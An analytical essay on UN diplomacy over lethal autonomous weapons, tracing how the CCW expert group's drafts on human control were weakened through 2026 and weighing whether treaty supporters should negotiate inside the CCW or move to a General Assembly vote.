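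The biggest change to the draft came early. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version prohibited the use of weapons that operated without this control and judgment. By December 2025, the draft no longer contained that prohibition and said that states "should" take the measures for achieving control.

States also disagreed about whether the law already required human control and judgment. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC thought international humanitarian law did, at least implicitly. The United States considered them useful guidance but not a legal requirement. In the December draft, the chair moved the phrase from the box on existing law to the one on rules specific to autonomous weapons. This arguably helped the American side, because the draft no longer presented human control as an existing legal requirement.

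The American proposal of March 2026 would have weakened the standard further, because a commander can act in good faith and with care and still be unable to limit what a weapon does. Varella links the proposal to a dispute in which the US government had penalised the AI company Anthropic for refusing to allow its model in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute may have hardened the American position, but the United States had taken that position years earlier.

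In the final session the chair proposed "control and human judgment", reordering the earlier phrase so that "human" described only the judgment. Israel welcomed the change, saying the old phrase could lead readers to think a person must control the system throughout its operation. The United Kingdom argued that human control is only one kind of control, since armed forces also rely on governance rules and limits built into equipment. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both words. Greece preferred the old version but accepted the new one because the paragraph also made clear that humans exercise the control.

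However, they could do so "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh feared that this would let human involvement become remote or procedural. The concern is justified, because an engineer who programs a geographical limit months before an attack could be said to exercise indirect control without knowing anything about the people who will be there.

Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this would contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible for air defence. The objection is strong for defence against missiles that arrive within seconds but much weaker for a drone that circles for an hour, so a rule could treat the two differently.

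### What the group cut in September 2026

The chair made the first large cut on Thursday 3 September, deleting the paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons. According to a UN transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Another UN transcript shows that Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the loss. Norway called what remained a "razor-thin landing zone".

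On Friday evening the group still had no final report, so the chair suspended the meeting and stopped the clock. The official date of adoption is therefore 4 September, although the session ended in the early hours of 5 September.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the group also cut references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to systems being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable before adopting the text. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others. Austria also complained of fundamental last-minute changes by "a few delegations", but did not name them.

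The loss of traceability could matter a great deal after an unlawful attack. If nobody can reconstruct why a weapon chose a target, investigators will struggle to tell a commander's mistake from a software fault, and the report's accountability provisions will be harder to apply. The chair had earlier defended the traceability paragraph, saying that many delegations considered it essential.

Human Rights Watch also says that the report refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas the draft referred to international law in general. The chair described the standard slightly more broadly, as international law "applicable in armed conflict". Because both versions concern armed conflict, they offer little protection against police use of autonomous weapons.

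France was pleased with the result but named further gaps, including reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications. This omission is serious for weapons that depend on software, because an update made after a weapon passes its legal review could change how it chooses targets.

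The description of the weapons survived, but the chair complicated it shortly before adoption. He put on record that a system's capabilities count, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group that the attackers have chosen themselves, in remarks transcribed by the United Nations. A weapon told to find tanks is covered, but one sent against a particular column of tanks apparently may not be, even if it decides which of them to hit. This distinction will be hard to apply when the "group" is scattered across a city. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether this was "consensus without agreement".

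Türkiye joined the consensus on the report only after stating that it created no new legal obligations, that "control and human judgment" set no new standard, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Austria accepted the same report and said that it should now serve as the basis for negotiating such a treaty.

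## Where to negotiate: consensus in Geneva or a vote elsewhere

The GGE sent its September 2026 report to the Review Conference, where any state party could stop it from leading to a treaty. Some campaigners had long argued that treaty supporters should move to a forum that decides by vote.

### The case for leaving

A single state blocked formal proceedings at the annual meeting of CCW states in November 2023. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, report that Russia objected to observers taking part as the meeting was confirming its rules of procedure. Observers include UN agencies, the ICRC and campaigners, and Russia wanted them to speak only in informal sessions. At least 22 delegations, including the United States and the United Kingdom, defended the usual practice. Russia rejected every compromise the chair offered, and after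 a full day of argument the whole meeting went ahead informally.

On the last day, observers had to leave the room while states discussed the final report, which contained the GGE's new mandate. The public therefore has no independent account of which states weakened the mandate.

Varella and Acheson concluded that states should move the issue to a more democratic forum. The episode supports their conclusion because Russia's objection had nothing to do with weapons. Under consensus, a state that dislikes the direction of the talks can use up the time on procedure instead of arguing against a treaty, and it loses little by doing so.

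Six months earlier, Acheson (2023) had made the case for leaving in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, predicting that the GGE would get about ten meeting days a year, because Russia would not allow more, and a mandate much like the old one. The prediction about meeting days was correct, but the one about the mandate was too pessimistic. The new mandate was to develop elements of an instrument, and it led to a detailed draft, although the group cut that draft heavily before adopting it.

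Acheson answers the usual objection, that a treaty needs the states that make the weapons, by arguing that most disarmament has come from governments worried about human suffering, working with campaigners and the ICRC. The treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) fit this description. After the CCW failed to deliver a ban in either case, Canada invited other governments to negotiate separately on landmines, and Norway later did the same for cluster munitions. Each process took less than two years from launch to signature. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons came from a conference that the General Assembly voted to set up, over the opposition of most nuclear-armed states.

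### The case for staying

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW and have joined its 1995 protocol banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. States adopted that protocol by consensus before the weapons were in wide use, and campaigners wanted the same for autonomous weapons. None of the five has joined the mine ban treaty. A modest rule that the largest armies accept could change their conduct more than a strict one they ignore.

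The blinding laser precedent has limits. Few armies thought they needed those lasers, but many now think they need autonomy, partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

Many governments that want a treaty also want to negotiate it in the CCW. In November 2023 Colombia, Guatemala and South Africa were among the states that supported addressing the issue there, alongside India, Türkiye and the United States. China said it would support a binding ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons once states had a common understanding of the definition and "conditions are ripe", which lets it wait indefinitely. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes a statement Brazil delivered for 42 countries in September 2025, in which they said they were ready for negotiations "within the CCW". By August 2026 more than 70 states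 were willing to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them. Some of these governments might not follow Austria or Mexico into negotiations outside the convention.

However, a CCW protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so a military power could spend years weakening a text in negotiations and then refuse to join. The case for staying in the CCW therefore depends on whether these powers will ever accept a rule that changes what they do. After more than a decade of talks, Russia and the United States have shown little sign that they will.

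### Do such treaties influence states that stay out?

Acheson says that earlier treaties affected the development, possession and use of weapons, but gives no examples in the editorial. Two examples involve the United States, which never joined the mine ban treaty or the cluster munitions treaty. Even so, it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and in 2014 it limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, stopped production in 2016 after sales fell and investors objected.

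Such restraint may not survive a serious war. The United States loosened its landmine policy in 2020, tightened it again in 2022 and approved a transfer of mines to Ukraine in 2024, a year after sending it cluster munitions. Russia, which joined neither treaty, has used both weapons extensively there. Even member states can withdraw, and Le Poidevin's March 2026 Reuters report mentioned recent European withdrawals from the mine ban treaty over Russian threats. The nuclear ban has had even less visible effect on the states it was aimed at, none of which has joined.

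So Acheson's claim is partly right. A treaty can make a weapon embarrassing to buy, sell or invest in, but the embarrassment matters most when an army can manage without the weapon, and much less to a government that thinks it may lose a war.

Autonomous weapons are probably a harder case than landmines. An inspector can identify a mine by looking at it, but a software setting may be the only difference between a drone that waits for a pilot's approval and one that doesn't. Outsiders would struggle to prove that a strike was autonomous, and a government that can plausibly deny using a banned weapon has less reason to fear the stigma. But the weapons depend on software companies that also sell to civilians and may care more about their reputation than mine manufacturers did. If their engineers refuse the work, as WILPF urges, that could have some effect even in countries that never sign a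 treaty.

### From Belén to Vienna

In 2023, supporters of a treaty began holding their own conferences. The first, in Costa Rica on 23 and 24 February, produced the Belén Communiqué, which called for the urgent negotiation of a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations.

Sources give different numbers for the communiqué because they count different groups of states. According to Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states issued the communiqué but only 29 took part in the conference. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Stop Killer Robots Global Meeting Showcases Campaign’s Strength* adds 13 observer states. The figure of 36 in Varella and Acheson's report also includes signatories to a later Ibero-American statement.

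Moyes (2023), who works for Article 36, admits in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* that the communiqué set no specific roadmap, but thinks it mattered because it made work outside the CCW normal and included Caribbean states that do not belong to the convention. Although the conference was not a CCW meeting, Reaching Critical Will reprinted the communiqué in English and Spanish in its first CCW Report of 2023, according to its *Work on autonomous weapon systems gets underway in 2023* (2023).

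Other regions followed. In September 2023 the fifteen-member Caribbean Community adopted a declaration in Trinidad and Tobago supporting a treaty. In December the Philippines hosted Indo-Pacific states in Manila, but they did not adopt a common position. West African states met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024 and issued a communiqué through their regional bloc, ECOWAS, that also called for a binding instrument.

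The largest conference was Austria's, in Vienna. Reaching Critical Will's *2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives its title as "Humanity at the Crossroads" and its dates as 29 and 30 April 2024. Participants came from 144 states, more states than belong to the CCW. The outcome was a chair's summary, written by Austria, that called for urgent work towards a legal instrument. The participating states did not negotiate the summary, so attendance does not show that a government agreed with it.

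Statements by blocs can also exaggerate support for a treaty. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* notes that the Non-Aligned Movement, then with 125 states, had promoted a treaty before Belén. But India, a member of that movement, is one of the firmest opponents of a treaty in Geneva. The regional texts are better evidence of support because they deal only with autonomous weapons and come from governments that met to discuss them.

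### The General Assembly

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In October 2022, 70 states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons there. In *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems*, Stop Killer Robots said the states had overcome divisions entrenched in the CCW, but acknowledged that they still disagreed on what form a response should take.

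Austria then led a series of resolutions. The First Committee votes on each text in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally confirms the result in December.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report on them |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Set up two days of informal consultations in New York |
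| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Urged CCW states to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to negotiations |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States voted for the first two but joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in opposing the third. India moved from voting against in 2023 to abstaining in 2024. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a further resolution, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

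The first resolution led to the Secretary-General's 2024 report, for which WILPF wrote its submission. The second led to consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, which 96 states attended. Although the meeting had no power to decide anything, states outside the CCW could take part on equal terms, and the programme included human rights, ethics and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, which the Geneva talks tend to leave aside.

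These majorities are impressive, but they were for a report or two days of talks, not a treaty. About 100 states were calling for binding rules at the Review Conference, some 60 fewer than voted for the latest resolution. The resolutions have also left the drafting to the CCW, and the 2025 text explicitly relied on it.

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the 2026 deadline in a July 2023 policy paper, *A New Agenda for Peace*. That October, he and the president of the ICRC jointly called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, though neither had the authority to compel them. In March 2026 the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Le Poidevin that they would realistically miss the date.

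ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. The original appeal asked for a finished treaty by then, but states met neither target.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW itself had done little to prepare. The 42 countries submitted their statement to its annual meeting in November 2025, but Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, written by Varella, records that the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. The meeting did set the dates of the Review Conference, 16 to 20 November 2026.

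Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee handling the issue, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft by the end of that period. His plan was slower but more likely to win over reluctant governments.

The conference opened on Monday with another dispute about observers. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the dispute disrupted the first day, and that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure later forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Russia had used much the same tactic in 2023.

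Support for a treaty was nevertheless broad. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A clear majority had backed Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states wanted the faster one.

The text became weaker during the week. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Magnus Løvold (2026) of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Løvold writes that by Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording states have not agreed on. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

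On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, supporters of a treaty accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then gave up that presumption. At about 2:00 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

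The conference ended after 4:00 on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that the agreement leaves open whether any new measures will be legally binding.

The fight over "negotiate" may have received too much attention, because "elaborate" can also mean drafting a treaty at the UN. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. On paper, the new CCW mandate is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. The loss of "protocol" and of "prohibitions and restrictions" was more damaging, since opponents can now argue that voluntary guidelines would fulfil the mandate.

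Responsibility is clearer for Russia than for the United States. Farge writes that the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in the headline, but the objections in the account of the final night are Russia's, and some are secondhand because the meeting was closed. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States may have been content to let Russia object.

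Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Farge the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, complained to the Associated Press of "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

The CCW Report has no known verdict on the conference, and its earlier editorials suggest two different ones. In 2023 Varella and Acheson wrote that anything less than a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument would not be meaningful progress, and by that standard the conference failed. By March 2026, however, Varella was urging delegations to launch negotiations at the same conference. The programme could support this without trusting consensus. More than 70 states were ready to negotiate, which made another attempt at the CCW reasonable,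 and a public failure there could help persuade hesitant governments to look elsewhere.

### Ways to reach a vote

Løvold thinks states that are serious about the issue must now act outside the CCW. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW's members could not agree. They could do so in several ways.

One government could invite willing states to negotiate, as Canada and Norway did. This is the quickest method and gives opponents the least influence, but a government has to lead the process and help pay for it. Austria is an obvious candidate because it hosted the Vienna conference and worked on the resolutions.

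The General Assembly could instead call a negotiating conference, as it did in December 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. That vote was 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, and 122 states adopted the treaty the following July. Important questions in the Assembly require a two-thirds majority of the states voting, so the 98 supporters of a binding instrument would be enough if no more than 49 states voted against. But some of the 98 might refuse to bypass the CCW, and supporters would also need votes from the 67 UN members that do not belong to it.

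The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, suggests a compromise. States negotiated it under a consensus rule until March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a week later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The major exporters had helped write the treaty but could not block it there. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but never ratified it and renounced its signature in 2019.

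Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the GGE's work to the Assembly in the same way. They would have to choose between the weak September report, which every CCW state accepted, and the stronger draft of December 2025, which Russia and the United States did not. It would also be harder politically than in 2013, when the United States sided with the majority.

States can attend the CCW talks until 2028 while they prepare a treaty elsewhere. Russia could use a second process as an excuse to stall the CCW talks, but it has already stalled them without that excuse. The larger difficulty is that small foreign ministries have few disarmament diplomats and may not be able to staff two negotiations at once.
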